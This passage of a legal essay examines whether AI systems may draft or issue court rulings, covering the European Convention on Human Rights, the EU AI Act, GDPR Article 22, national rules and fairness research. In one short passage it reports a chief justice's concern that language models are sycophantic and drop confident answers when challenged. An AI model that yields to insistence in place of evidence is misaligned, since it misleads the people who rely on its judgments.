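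The Convention doesn't state that a tribunal must consist of people, probably because nobody in 1950 could imagine anything else. To test independence, the European Court of Human Rights considers how a tribunal's members are appointed, their term of office, their protection from outside pressure and whether the body appears independent. These criteria fit software badly, because a program has no term of office and whoever runs it can replace it at any time. The words "established by law" also cover how judges are chosen. In *Ástráðsson v. Iceland*, one of the cases in the digest legalblog.ie's *Independent Courts [ECHR]*, grave irregularities in the appointment of a single judge were enough for a violation.

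*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), a Polish law article, concludes that Article 6 already implicitly requires a human judge and that states should add this requirement to its text. The senior English judge Geoffrey Vos, in *Keynote Speech* (2025), thought an AI was "probably not" a tribunal under Article 6 but could see both sides.

Marcin Gorski, the Łódź law professor who described the Polish payment-order frauds, thinks independence is the wrong objection to AI judges. In *Why a Human Court?*, he argues that independence means freedom from interference, and that education, legal databases and prejudice "programme" human judges too. A government that secretly adjusted an algorithm to win its cases would commit the same wrong as one that telephoned a judge to influence a ruling. Gorski adds that an expert can inspect the data behind an AI's judgments,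 while nobody can inspect a judge's mind. That advantage is limited because most developers of large language models keep their training data secret, and the data alone wouldn't explain a particular ruling.

Gorski's own objection is about fairness. Strasbourg case law obliges a court to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, for example, the European Court criticised national courts for making no effort to analyse one of the applicant's allegations. Gorski doubts that AI can weigh interlinked pieces of evidence or sense what a society accepts as fair, but makes an exception for payment orders on undisputed invoices.

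Gorski limited this argument to AI "in its current state of development", and part of it is already out of date because current models can compare evidence across a long file. But the duty to examine a case properly is the same for a machine as for a judge. A fixed-text system with no field for a driver's medical emergency fails this duty, and so does a judge who signs the rejection without reading the driver's letter. Ulenaers (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Right to a Fair Trial*, assessed both an AI assistant and a robot judge against Article 6 and preferred the assistant, arguing that justice is a social process.

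Whoever controls the software's updates could still threaten a court's independence. Justice ministries help pay for and build much of the software that courts use, and the state is a party in asylum and detention cases. In *Ettl v. Austria*, the European Court accepted civil servants as members of a tribunal because safeguards protected them from interference. By analogy, a court could probably use a ministry's software if judges decide which facts and groups the software uses and must approve every change. OLGA's senates defined the facts and groups themselves.

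### A machine first, a judge later

Article 6 leaves more room for automation before a case reaches court. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), which concerned a fine for a traffic offence, the European Court accepted that an administrative authority may punish minor offences as long as the person can take the decision to a tribunal that meets all the requirements of Article 6. A city could probably let software issue parking fines, and even reject the first objection, if a judge can then rehear the whole case.

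A court can't rely on the same argument. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a judge who had investigated a suspect later sat on the panel that convicted him. Belgium argued that an appeal had been available. The European Court replied that a court in the ordinary sense must satisfy Article 6 from the first instance. It could therefore be unlawful for a court to issue its first judgment using a program that an authority could lawfully use for its first step.

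The difference between an authority's decision and a court ruling matters because someone who rejects an authority's decision still has a full first hearing ahead, whereas someone who has lost in court can only appeal. The provisional ruling described earlier, which lapses as soon as the person objects, lies between the two. It would be easier to defend under Article 6 because objecting is free and a judge then reads the case afresh.

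A drafting system also has to meet some conditions, even though a judge signs the result. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, part of a handbook on AI and human rights, equality of arms (each side's right to argue its case on equal terms) means that parties should know what role a system plays, what criteria it uses and how it could affect the outcome. Courts may not cut short a party's right to respond just to save time. For template rulings, this suggests that courts should tell parties which group their file is in and why, so that they can object to the grouping.

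In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that the French courts had violated the right of access to a court by insisting on electronic filing even though the platform made it impractical for the applicant. A court that accepts claims through a standard form therefore needs to offer another way to file for people whose case doesn't fit the form.

### Why Germany reserves the final decision for judges

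Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". In its May 2026 answer to parliament, the federal government treated it as settled that the constitution reserves this power for judges. It concluded that a human must always make the final decision and take responsibility for it, and that courts may use AI only as support.

A government's answer to parliament doesn't bind any court, but the neighbouring articles of the constitution support this reading. Article 97 makes judges independent and protects them from dismissal, which would be pointless for a program. Article 101 guarantees everyone their lawful judge, and Article 103 gives them the right to be heard. The German Judiciary Act requires judges to have German nationality and a legal qualification.

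Article 97 is hard to reconcile with the view that Article 92 requires only a neutral body separate from the government. A defender of automated judgments could use that view to argue that parliament could allow them by amending the Judiciary Act. The act is an ordinary statute, and it is the only law that explicitly limits the office of judge to people.

A better counterargument depends on what counts as judicial power. In a 2001 case on the review of elections in Hesse, the Federal Constitutional Court described final and binding decisions on legal disputes as typical of judicial power. An automated payment order does not settle the dispute if the debtor objects, which helps explain how Germany could automate these orders without amending the constitution. Parliament also lets authorities punish minor offences because the person can demand that a judge decide the case. A provisional automated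 ruling could probably be constitutional on the same grounds, but an automated judgment that ends a dispute could not, at least without a constitutional amendment.

Article 92 doesn't specify how much work a judge must do before signing. Trainee lawyers have long drafted German judgments, and nobody considers them the judges in those cases. Article 103 is stricter because it requires the court to note and consider what the parties have written. The Federal Constitutional Court presumes that courts do this unless particular circumstances suggest otherwise. A passenger whose main argument is missing from the ruling may be able to rebut the presumption. But if the template happens to mention the argument, the passenger will probably fail, even if no person read the argument.

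### The AI Act regulates court software but doesn't ban it

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their intended use, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific set of facts. The legislature included them because it was worried about biased, wrong or opaque results. Courts may use high-risk systems, but these must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

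Recital 61 in the Act's preamble states that final decision-making in court "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create a prohibition by themselves. The Act's list of banned practices doesn't include automated judgments, and its rule on human oversight doesn't require a person to approve every output. The Act alone therefore probably doesn't make a fully automated ruling illegal, so the obstacle has to come from Article 6 of the Convention or from national law. Point 8(a) refers only to systems that "assist" a judge, so on a literal reading a system that replaces the judge would fall outside the rules, which would be odd, as Vos also points out.

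Article 6(3) of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 6 of the Convention) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
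- performs a preparatory task before the real assessment, such as indexing files

The system's provider decides whether an exemption applies, and must document and register that decision. A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their reliability or behaviour. Grouping asylum seekers by how credible they seem would be profiling, but grouping passengers by flight number would not.

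### How the Commission would classify court tools

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, apply these rules to courts in detail. One example, which closely resembles OLGA, is a system that extracts the relevant facts from the claims, clusters the files, searches earlier decisions for similar cases, and suggests text modules for the ruling based on how those cases ended. The Commission classes the whole system as high-risk because its combined output may influence individual decisions. If the software did only the extraction and clustering, it could qualify as preparatory and be exempt from the requirements.

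The table shows this example and others from the draft. The same examples appear in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| What the AI system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Extracts facts and clusters similar files, nothing more | Can be exempt |
| Also finds earlier decisions and suggests text | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders from templates | High-risk |
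| Sorts new cases by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Also recommends whether a case is admissible | High-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt, if it suggests no answers |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) |

In the Commission's view, a system that drafts judgments is high-risk even if the claim is worth only €250 and the system only combines structured data with a legal template, because the draft is so close to the decision that no exemption applies. Human involvement can show that a task is preparatory, but a provider can't avoid that classification merely by requiring a judge's sign-off. The Commission also assesses connected modules together, so that a provider can't avoid the rules by selling the extraction, search and drafting as three products.

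The exemption for clustering is the weakest part of the draft, because putting an appeal in the group for dismissal already largely decides it. A tool that only groups diesel appeals could be exempt even if a clerk then takes the prepared dismissal for each group from a folder. Other passages would support a stricter approach, since they require a preparatory task to have very little influence on the later assessment and don't count sorting that involves a value judgment as a narrow procedural task. A sensible rule would exempt tools that group appeals by neutral facts, such as engine type, and treat tools that sort appeals into a group labelled "no prospect of success" as high-risk.

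By this standard, OLGA is high-risk. Frauke probably is too, even though the judge chooses the outcome first, because the Commission considers drafting the reasons enough to make a system high-risk. The same would apply to the AI that the Rotterdam district court used to help draft the reasons for a criminal sentence, in an experiment described in the European Criminal Bar Association's *Call for input of the Special Rapporteur* (2025). MAKI is harder to classify. Extracting facts could be exempt, but the Commission suggests that selecting or summarising the key arguments may not be.

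The AI Act probably doesn't cover Germany's payment-order program, despite the Commission's example. The Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only executes rules written by people, and the program mostly checks fields on a form. A language model that replaced it would be covered. The portals that file flight claims also fall outside point 8(a) because they act for passengers and not for a court, so a company can use AI to generate 10,000 claims under lighter rules than those for a court that uses AI to answer them.

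### When the rules apply

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding. Their general part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not done so by early December.

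The requirements have also been delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed their application to court systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

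The rules generally apply to a system already in use by December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. That deadline probably covers courts, in which case Stuttgart could run OLGA unchanged until then without meeting the requirements. A court that adds a language model to an old system after December 2027 may have to meet them at once.

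Certain users of high-risk systems must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from the same date and that the Commission is collecting comments on an assessment template until 15 January 2027.

### The right not to face a purely automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A court ruling has legal effects by definition.

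The right has three exceptions. An automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Courts could hardly use the first two, because a judgment isn't part of a contract and the losing party is unlikely to consent. Article 22 therefore stops a court from automating rulings on its own initiative, but a legislature could permit it under the third exception, subject to the constitution and Article 6 of the Convention. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter for the driver with the medical emergency and for many asylum seekers.

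Article 22 protects only natural persons, so an airline couldn't rely on it if software ordered the airline to pay €400. The airline could still rely on Article 6 of the Convention, which also protects companies. Criminal cases come under a separate EU directive, which bans purely automated decisions with adverse effects unless a law permits them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

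The GDPR applies to courts, but data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, because that could threaten judges' independence. A person who suspects that no judge considered their file would normally have to raise this on appeal. The German government considers existing data protection law comprehensive but is still examining whether the use of AI in courts requires more legislation.

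The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 gives some reason to doubt that a judge's signature takes a ruling outside Article 22. A German credit agency scored people on how likely they were to repay a loan, and banks used the scores to decide whether to lend. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

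A drafting system could be in the same position as the credit agency if judges adopt nearly all its drafts unchanged. The comparison isn't perfect, because a judge, unlike a bank, has a legal duty to examine each case. But a court would be much safer legally if it could show that judges read the files and sometimes reject the drafts than if it could only point to their signatures.

### National rules

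Spain limits automated court acts to steps that require no legal interpretation. Italy's restriction is broader. Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. Article 15 of the AI bill that the Italian Senate approved in March 2025 set similar limits, according to ECBA. Until the AI Act fully applies, the justice ministry must authorise any use of AI in the ordinary courts. Italian courts could therefore use AI to draft rulings but not to issue them, even for an undisputed debt.

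Brazil's requirement that a person review generated text comes from Resolution 615/2025 of the National Justice Council, which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts. The resolution also forbids judges to let generative AI make decisions autonomously. It classes software that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts as high-risk, but software that writes supporting text on a judge's instructions as low-risk, provided the judge supervises it and settles the final version. A tool like Frauke might therefore be low-risk in Brazil and high-risk in the EU. Brazilian judges can also choose whether to mention generative AI in the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with the Council of Europe's view that parties should know about its use.

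In January 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT about the law in a case over whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment, and included the answers in the ruling. In ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before consulting ChatGPT. It held that AI may not replace a judge's reasoning, and that judges who use it must be open about this and verify the results. Courts can use AI for tasks such as summarising and correcting texts. Under this judgment, it is doubtful that a system could lawfully propose the reasons for a ruling before the judge has formed a view, and a fully automated ruling would be unlawful.

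In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that encourages courts to use AI widely, including for drafting documents, but prohibits it from deciding cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for the decision and may stop using it at any time. AI systems already generate judgments in China's internet courts under human oversight, according to *Robot judge*, a note by the Estonian law firm Ellex. The freedom to stop using AI probably protects judges less when their performance reviews record disagreements with the software, as they do with FaXin.

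In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a much stricter policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to arrive at any finding, order or judgment, though they may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, with human checks. A drafting system that proposes an outcome would break this rule even if the judge reviewed every word.

| | Drafting system | Fully automated ruling on a disputed claim |
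|---|---|---|
| Germany | Lawful | Unlawful as a final judgment |
| Italy | Lawful with the ministry's authorisation | Unlawful |
| Brazil | Lawful if the judge directs and reviews it | Unlawful |
| Colombia | Lawful for support, doubtful if it supplies the reasoning | Unlawful |
| China | Lawful and encouraged | Not permitted |
| Kerala, India | Unlawful if it proposes findings or an outcome | Unlawful |

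Some of these bans would be much easier to lift than others. Kerala's High Court could rewrite its policy and Brazil's National Justice Council could amend its resolution without a vote in parliament, though both would still have to respect their countries' constitutions. Italy would need a new statute. Germany would have to amend its constitution to let AI issue final judgments, and it would still be bound by Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Strasbourg court has apparently not yet decided an Article 6 case about an AI judge.

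## Should a person with a routine case be entitled to a human judge?

Legislatures could lift many of the bans just described. It is hardest to decide whether they should for routine cases, because the human judge guaranteed by law will often do little more than approve a standard text.

### What delay costs

Advocates of automation point out that people wait too long for a ruling. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, gives the example of personal injury compensation, which an AI could calculate from published precedents in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. Someone who can't work because of the injury spends those years without the money, and may accept a poor settlement to get some of it sooner.

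India has the most extreme numbers. The Blavatnik School of Government (2026) puts the backlog there at more than 50 million cases and estimates that judges would need over 300 years to resolve them at the current pace. The estimate presumably describes how slowly the backlog shrinks once new cases are counted, which would be by about 167,000 cases a year. India's courts surely decide far more cases than that, since even North Rhine-Westphalia's local courts receive more civil suits each year. If this reading is right, a small increase in output would matter a lot. For example, if the courts decide 20 million cases a year, deciding 1 per cent more would more than double the speed at which the backlog shrinks.

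Automation could also make rulings more consistent. Two passengers from the same flight shouldn't get different answers because one of them got a stricter judge, and few people will appeal over €400 to correct this. A fixed-text system gives the same answer to the same data, even when that answer is wrong. Judges who use the same template get most of the same consistency, so this is a better argument for templates than for removing the judge.

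### When a template pays for itself

Judges can use time saved on routine cases for difficult ones. The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when such savings are likely. A rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves this to whoever applies it later. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the details first, but less work to apply, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often a situation arises.

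The same reasoning applies to template rulings. Suppose judges need 400 hours to prepare a template, which then cuts the time per case from 3 hours to 15 minutes. This saves 2.75 hours per case, so the judges recover the 400 hours with the 146th case (400 / 2.75 ≈ 145.5). The table shows how this changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Cases needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes per case, no complications | 146 |
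| One file in ten is an exception and takes another 3 hours | 164 |
| Judges spend an hour on each draft | 200 |
| A new precedent forces 200 hours of rewriting | 219 |

A court with thousands of flight claims easily passes all of these thresholds, but a court with 60 appeals about one engine doesn't. Starting too early is also risky. If a higher court changes the law after 100 cases, the judges will have lost 125 hours overall and issued 100 rulings that are now doubtful.

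Kaplow's argument is about when to settle the law, though, not who should apply it. In this example, using a template and keeping the judge still saves 92 per cent of the time. Removing the judge would save only the remaining 15 minutes per case. For 10,000 cases a year that is 2,500 hours, or about one and a half judges if each works 1,600 hours. This seems a small amount of work to give 10,000 people a judge who has looked at their file, provided that the judge actually spends the 15 minutes on it. Spending 15 minutes on each of the 1.8 million payment-order cases in North Rhine-Westphalia would take about 280 judges, and most of the debtors never object. So the economic case for removing the judge is strong for undisputed debts but weak for most contested claims.

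### What the judge adds

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that the essence of a court case is the parties' right to take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. That right only makes sense if the person listening could change their mind. In most routine cases nothing the passenger writes will change the result, but neither the passenger nor the court can be sure of this until someone has considered what the passenger wrote.

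Language models respond to arguments, perhaps too readily. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) reports that Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, worries about their sycophancy and how calmly they withdraw a confident answer when challenged. A court should change its view because the airline has produced a runway log, not because its lawyer has repeated a point three times. Courts could test software for this by giving it the same file twice, first with better evidence added and then with only more insistence, though some human judges might also fail this test.

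News Arena's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, objects that AI can't recognise suffering, credibility, remorse or vulnerability as a person does. This matters a great deal in an asylum case but hardly at all in a flight claim. The article also warns of two-tier justice, in which people with small claims get a machine while others get a judge. That concern applies more widely, because a benefits dispute that looks simple on paper can still decide whether someone can pay the rent. Courts already have tiers, and at the European Court of Human Rights most applicants get a single judge while a few get seventeen. A lower tier is much easier to defend if people can leave it when their case turns out to be unusual.

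Accountability is another reason to want a human judge. Judges are rarely punished for honest mistakes, but they give reasons under their own names, and a higher court can say that they were wrong. If software issues the ruling, responsibility is spread among the ministry, the developer and the judges who approved the text. However, an auditor can run the same file through software a thousand times, which nobody can do with a judge.

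In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A human judge could one day be the defendant, which a machine never could, however good it became. The argument doesn't depend on human judges being more accurate or easier to hold to account. It is probably the strongest argument for a right to a human judge in criminal cases, but it has less force when an airline owes €400 to a company that bought the passenger's claim.

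The last argument is that automation could stop the law from developing. Vos fears that AI would keep deciding cases on the basis of what people thought at one point in time. Mass cases can change the law, as C-100/21 did for diesel buyers, and a system that filled in fixed-text dismissals would not have referred that question to the EU Court of Justice. But judges need to see only some ordinary cases for the law to develop. Courts could send them a selection, including cases in which the template gives a clear answer, without giving every claimant a right to a human judge.

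### Is there a general right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, examined arguments of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that they don't support a general right. Critics who call algorithms opaque, biased or careless tend to compare them with an ideal official, but real officials have the same faults. A hurried refusal from a person also isn't obviously more respectful than one from a machine. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one made by a system that meets demanding standards of accuracy and fairness.

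Huq's comparison with real officials is fair, and it is a problem for anyone who defends a judge who signs unread drafts. But his alternative is weak in individual cases, because a system can meet every standard and be accurate 98 per cent of the time, and people in the other 2 per cent still need a way to challenge the result. Huq also writes about the state's decisions in general, whereas people go to court to challenge those decisions. Vos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, relies on this difference. A government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a final court decision is that person's last chance to dispute it.

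The two views are compatible. If a human judge matters because the decision is final, people need one before they finally lose, but not necessarily for the first ruling. Vos leaves open whether a law on machine rulings should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case. To be of much use in routine cases, such an appeal would have to cover the facts as well as the law, since most of the difficulties in these cases are factual.

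### What judges said in 2026

Vos was the most prominent judge to expect machine rulings. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*, he was due to retire on 31 October as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In April he predicted that machines would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges, at first only with the parties' consent. He cited the French legal think tank Le Club des Juristes, which had recommended considering algorithms for compensation claims. In August he suggested that machines might also value shares in disputes between shareholders.

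Vos would allow machine rulings in court only with the parties' fully informed consent and new legislation. The legislation could take a long time. Lord Briggs, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, recommended in 2016 that a committee write rules for online courts. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2022, and the committee still hadn't issued final rules by May 2026 (Briggs, 2026, *AI and Civil Justice*).

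The consent condition also has a large gap, because a court could avoid it by keeping a judge who signs everything. Nobody has to consent when a judge has formally decided the case. Vos comes close to identifying this gap when he says that machine-made decisions are hard to separate from machine-assisted ones. He expects that a judge who faces 1,000 prepared decisions will end up approving the machine's recommendations.

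Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in London, said in June that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and mentioned traffic and parking disputes (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Parking is a sensible place to start, because the sums are small and a city can refund them. But a driver with a medical emergency also has a parking case, so the type of dispute can't be the only test of who is entitled to a human judge.

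Bell calls his approach "relatively conservative". Vos summarises his concerns as poor training data, embedded bias, confidentiality, cyber-security, invented citations and users who don't understand how the software works. Bell set out this view in a lecture on company directors' duties, which the Supreme Court of NSW's *Speeches by the Hon. Andrew Bell AC, Chief Justice of NSW* dates to 21 May 2026. It is therefore a view of AI in general and doesn't settle who should decide a parking fine. Developers could reduce many of these faults, so someone who shares Bell's concerns could accept machine rulings later, but someone who agrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could not.

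The most detailed proposal came from Joymalya Bagchi, a judge of India's Supreme Court. In a speech on 21 November, reported by Roy (2026) in *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*, he called for AI courts, open around the clock, for divorces by mutual consent, which he described as "completely non-adjudicatory exercises". He also wanted AI to take over requests for early hearings entirely, based on factors such as a case's age and how long similar cases take, and to give procedural directions, for example on extensions of time. For bounced cheques, land acquisition and commercial debts, AI would predict the verdict before the lawyers began to argue.

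Bagchi also set limits. He called for "AI-assisted adjudication and not AI-driven adjudication", as quoted by Kumar (2026) in *AI Can Handle Divorce Cases, SC Judge Makes an Interesting Proposal*. According to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026), he said that AI may come into the courtroom but may not sit in the judge's chair.

Some of the proposals, such as those covering divorce by mutual consent and requests for early hearings, are hard to reconcile with these limits. India's Hindu Marriage Act requires the court to hear a couple seeking divorce by mutual consent and to make such inquiry as it thinks fit. One spouse may have agreed under pressure from the other or from relatives, and checking for this is the judge's main job in such a case. Two signatures on a form won't reveal that pressure, although they are better evidence of agreement than a debtor's silence. A ruling on a request for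 an early hearing doesn't decide who is right, but if the request is refused, a tenant facing eviction next week may lose their home before the case is heard.

The predicted verdicts are the riskiest part. Bagchi would "let the argument start from there", so the judge would see the AI's answer first. In the Cartagena case, Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on the judge having decided before consulting the AI. Datzov's *AI Jurisprudence* (2024) divides judges' possible uses of AI into AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated. A hearing that starts from a predicted verdict is arguably AI-led, a category Bagchi's slogan leaves out.

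Other Indian judges would give AI a smaller role. N. V. Anjaria, also of the Supreme Court, accepted AI for finding patterns across hundreds of cases but not for deciding any of them, according to Prokerala's *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026) reports that a week after Bagchi's speech, the former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud insisted that "a human being decides and signs". According to Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts*, the Gujarat High Court's policy prohibits AI in adjudication and even in drafting judgments, which would rule out predicted verdicts there.

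Chandrachud has been more open to automation on another occasion. The Law Reporters' *Ex-CJI Chandrachud Sees AI Handling Cheque Bounce Cases as Feasible* reports that he considered it for bounced cheques, following the example of Delhi's virtual traffic courts, but would keep housing and rent cases under human supervision because vulnerable tenants could lose their homes. It makes more sense to sort cases by what the person could lose than by legal difficulty. But by that standard bounced cheques are a doubtful choice, because writing one can be a crime in India, punishable by prison.

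### Is consent free if the alternative is a long wait?

Suppose a court offers an injured cyclist a machine's ruling today or a judge's ruling in two years. The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with similar pressure in other settings. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a butcher accused of overcharging could pay a settlement or have his shop closed while he waited for trial. He paid, and the court held that he had not validly given up his right to a hearing. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the court treated arbitration as compulsory for the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, because she could refuse it only by giving up professional competition. In both cases, the alternative was so bad that accepting the offer showed little about what the person wanted.

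By this reasoning, a passenger waiting for €400 can probably consent freely, but a cyclist who can't pay the rent probably can't. The problem is worse when the state has allowed the delay. Article 6 guarantees both a tribunal and a decision within a reasonable time. A government that lets the queue grow to two years and then offers a ruling by AI is asking people to give up the first right to get the second. It would also have less reason to appoint more judges.

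Offering a choice between a machine ruling and a human judge could shorten the wait for a judge if the government kept the judges. Suppose 10,000 people are waiting for a court that decides 5,000 cases a year, so the last of them waits two years. If 6,000 choose a machine ruling, the remaining 4,000 wait less than ten months, and people feel less pressure to give up on a judge. If the government then removes half the judges to save money, the wait rises again to about 19 months. A law could prevent this by allowing courts to offer machine rulings only while the wait for a judge stays below a fixed limit.

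Consent also has to be informed, and the parties don't start with the same information. An airline that has received 5,000 machine rulings knows whether they are stricter than the judges' rulings, but a passenger doesn't. The court would need to publish how often each side wins in machine rulings and in human ones. Vos expects acceptance to "rapidly become automatic". That may be a good forecast, but automatic acceptance is not informed consent.

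Vos points out that people already accept machine decisions elsewhere. eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90 per cent of them without human intervention. This shows people like quick answers to small disputes, but a dissatisfied eBay customer can still go to court, while a person who has lost in court has no similar recourse. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, is fairly relaxed about machine decisions in arbitration, where parties choose their own procedure, and expects that "money will probably prevail". The same could happen in court if the machine were free and people had to pay for a human judge, and poorer people would be affected most.

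If both sides must consent, a defendant who benefits from delay can refuse. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service avoids this problem by making its decision binding on a bank if the customer accepts it. A customer who rejects it can still sue. Courts could treat machine rulings on flight claims the same way. But airlines would then lose their human judge without agreeing to it, which would breach Vos's principle unless companies have a weaker claim to a human judge than individuals do. That is plausible for a company with a legal department and thousands of similar cases, but a one-person business that owes a refund is much more like the passenger.

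### Do people find machine judges fair?

People may reject a correct ruling if they think the procedure was unfair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people judged the fairness of legal proceedings. The descriptions varied whether a human or an AI decided the case, whether the party got a hearing and whether the decision was understandable. Participants rated human judges as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave an understandable decision. The researchers thought such changes might even close the gap.

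Many people with routine cases never see a judge. Their realistic alternative to a machine is a judge who spends 15 minutes reading the file and sends a standard text. If being heard and given clear reasons helps a procedure seem fair, an automated procedure that asks people what happened and responds to what they say could seem fairer than a human judge who does neither, though it would still have to decide the case correctly.

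Later studies suggest that people's views of algorithms in court depend on the type of case and the machine's role. Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2023) that people recognised the advantages of algorithms in cost and speed but still trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel found in *Algorithms in the court* (2024) that people generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for analysing it, choosing the decision or carrying it out. With template rulings, people would probably be less bothered by AI extracting information from cases than by AI grouping them.

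These studies measure opinions about imagined cases. The participants hadn't waited two years for a judge or lost money because of a machine, so the results could be wrong in either direction. Vos believes younger people are less hostile to machine decisions, which would shrink any fairness gap over time, but he offers no survey to support this. He also notes that people may need days or months to accept an unwelcome outcome, however quickly the machine produces it. Someone whose claim is rejected after four minutes may well think it went unread, even if the software processed every word.

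### When AI writes the filings

Briggs expects AI to bring a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims from people without lawyers. Anyone can now describe a grievance to a free chatbot and get a passable claim in seconds, while court staff and judges need far longer to read it. Ten years ago the civil courts in England and Wales made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The pandemic wiped out that surplus, and the backlog in the criminal courts is likely to get public money first. Briggs concludes that the courts will have to automate much of their response or be overwhelmed. He thinks the public, not judges, should decide whether to automate the judging too, which he calls a "democratic question".

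The surge in cases is still partly a forecast. Vos reports that people have been bringing more cases since language models became widely available, and counts this as better access to justice. But German flight claims fell by a fifth in the first half of 2026, even though passengers had the same chatbots. Chatbots make it easier to sue by helping people draft claims, but the number of cases can depend more on whether defendants are willing to settle.

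AI can also save judges time when people use it to write their filings. Sue Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, told lawmakers that some judges find AI makes submissions from people without lawyers easier to follow (Austin, 2026, *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings*). Vos's colleagues have noticed better drafting too. A clear two-page claim takes less time to read than a rambling letter, so judges could get through more work in the same time.

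Better drafting also makes some cases less routine. Carmen Campbell, the hotel maid who had no lawyer at her benefits hearing, might have used a chatbot to explain why she couldn't do light work, which would have given the judge something specific to answer. As more people use AI to identify what is unusual about their cases, more files will contain an exception that someone has to assess.

Companies can do the same. An airline that used to write only "weather" in its defence, and lost in a standard ruling, can now generate five pages about each flight at almost no cost. Some of these filings will contain a real defence and others only padding, but a court can't tell which without examining them. If it uses software for this, a case might go through the passenger's chatbot, the airline's and the court's without anyone reading either side's arguments.

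An automated court might also attract more claims. Slow courts discourage some people from suing, including many with good cases. If a ruling took minutes and cost nothing, a claims portal could rewrite each rejected claim and resubmit it until one version succeeded. The court would need fees or strict limits on repeat filings, and either would also keep out some people whose first ruling was wrong.

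## How often would such rulings be wrong, and would a signing judge notice?

The best language models now follow the law more reliably than human judges do on short, well-defined legal questions. The clearest evidence comes from Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, who gave models two cases that other scholars had already tested on real judges.

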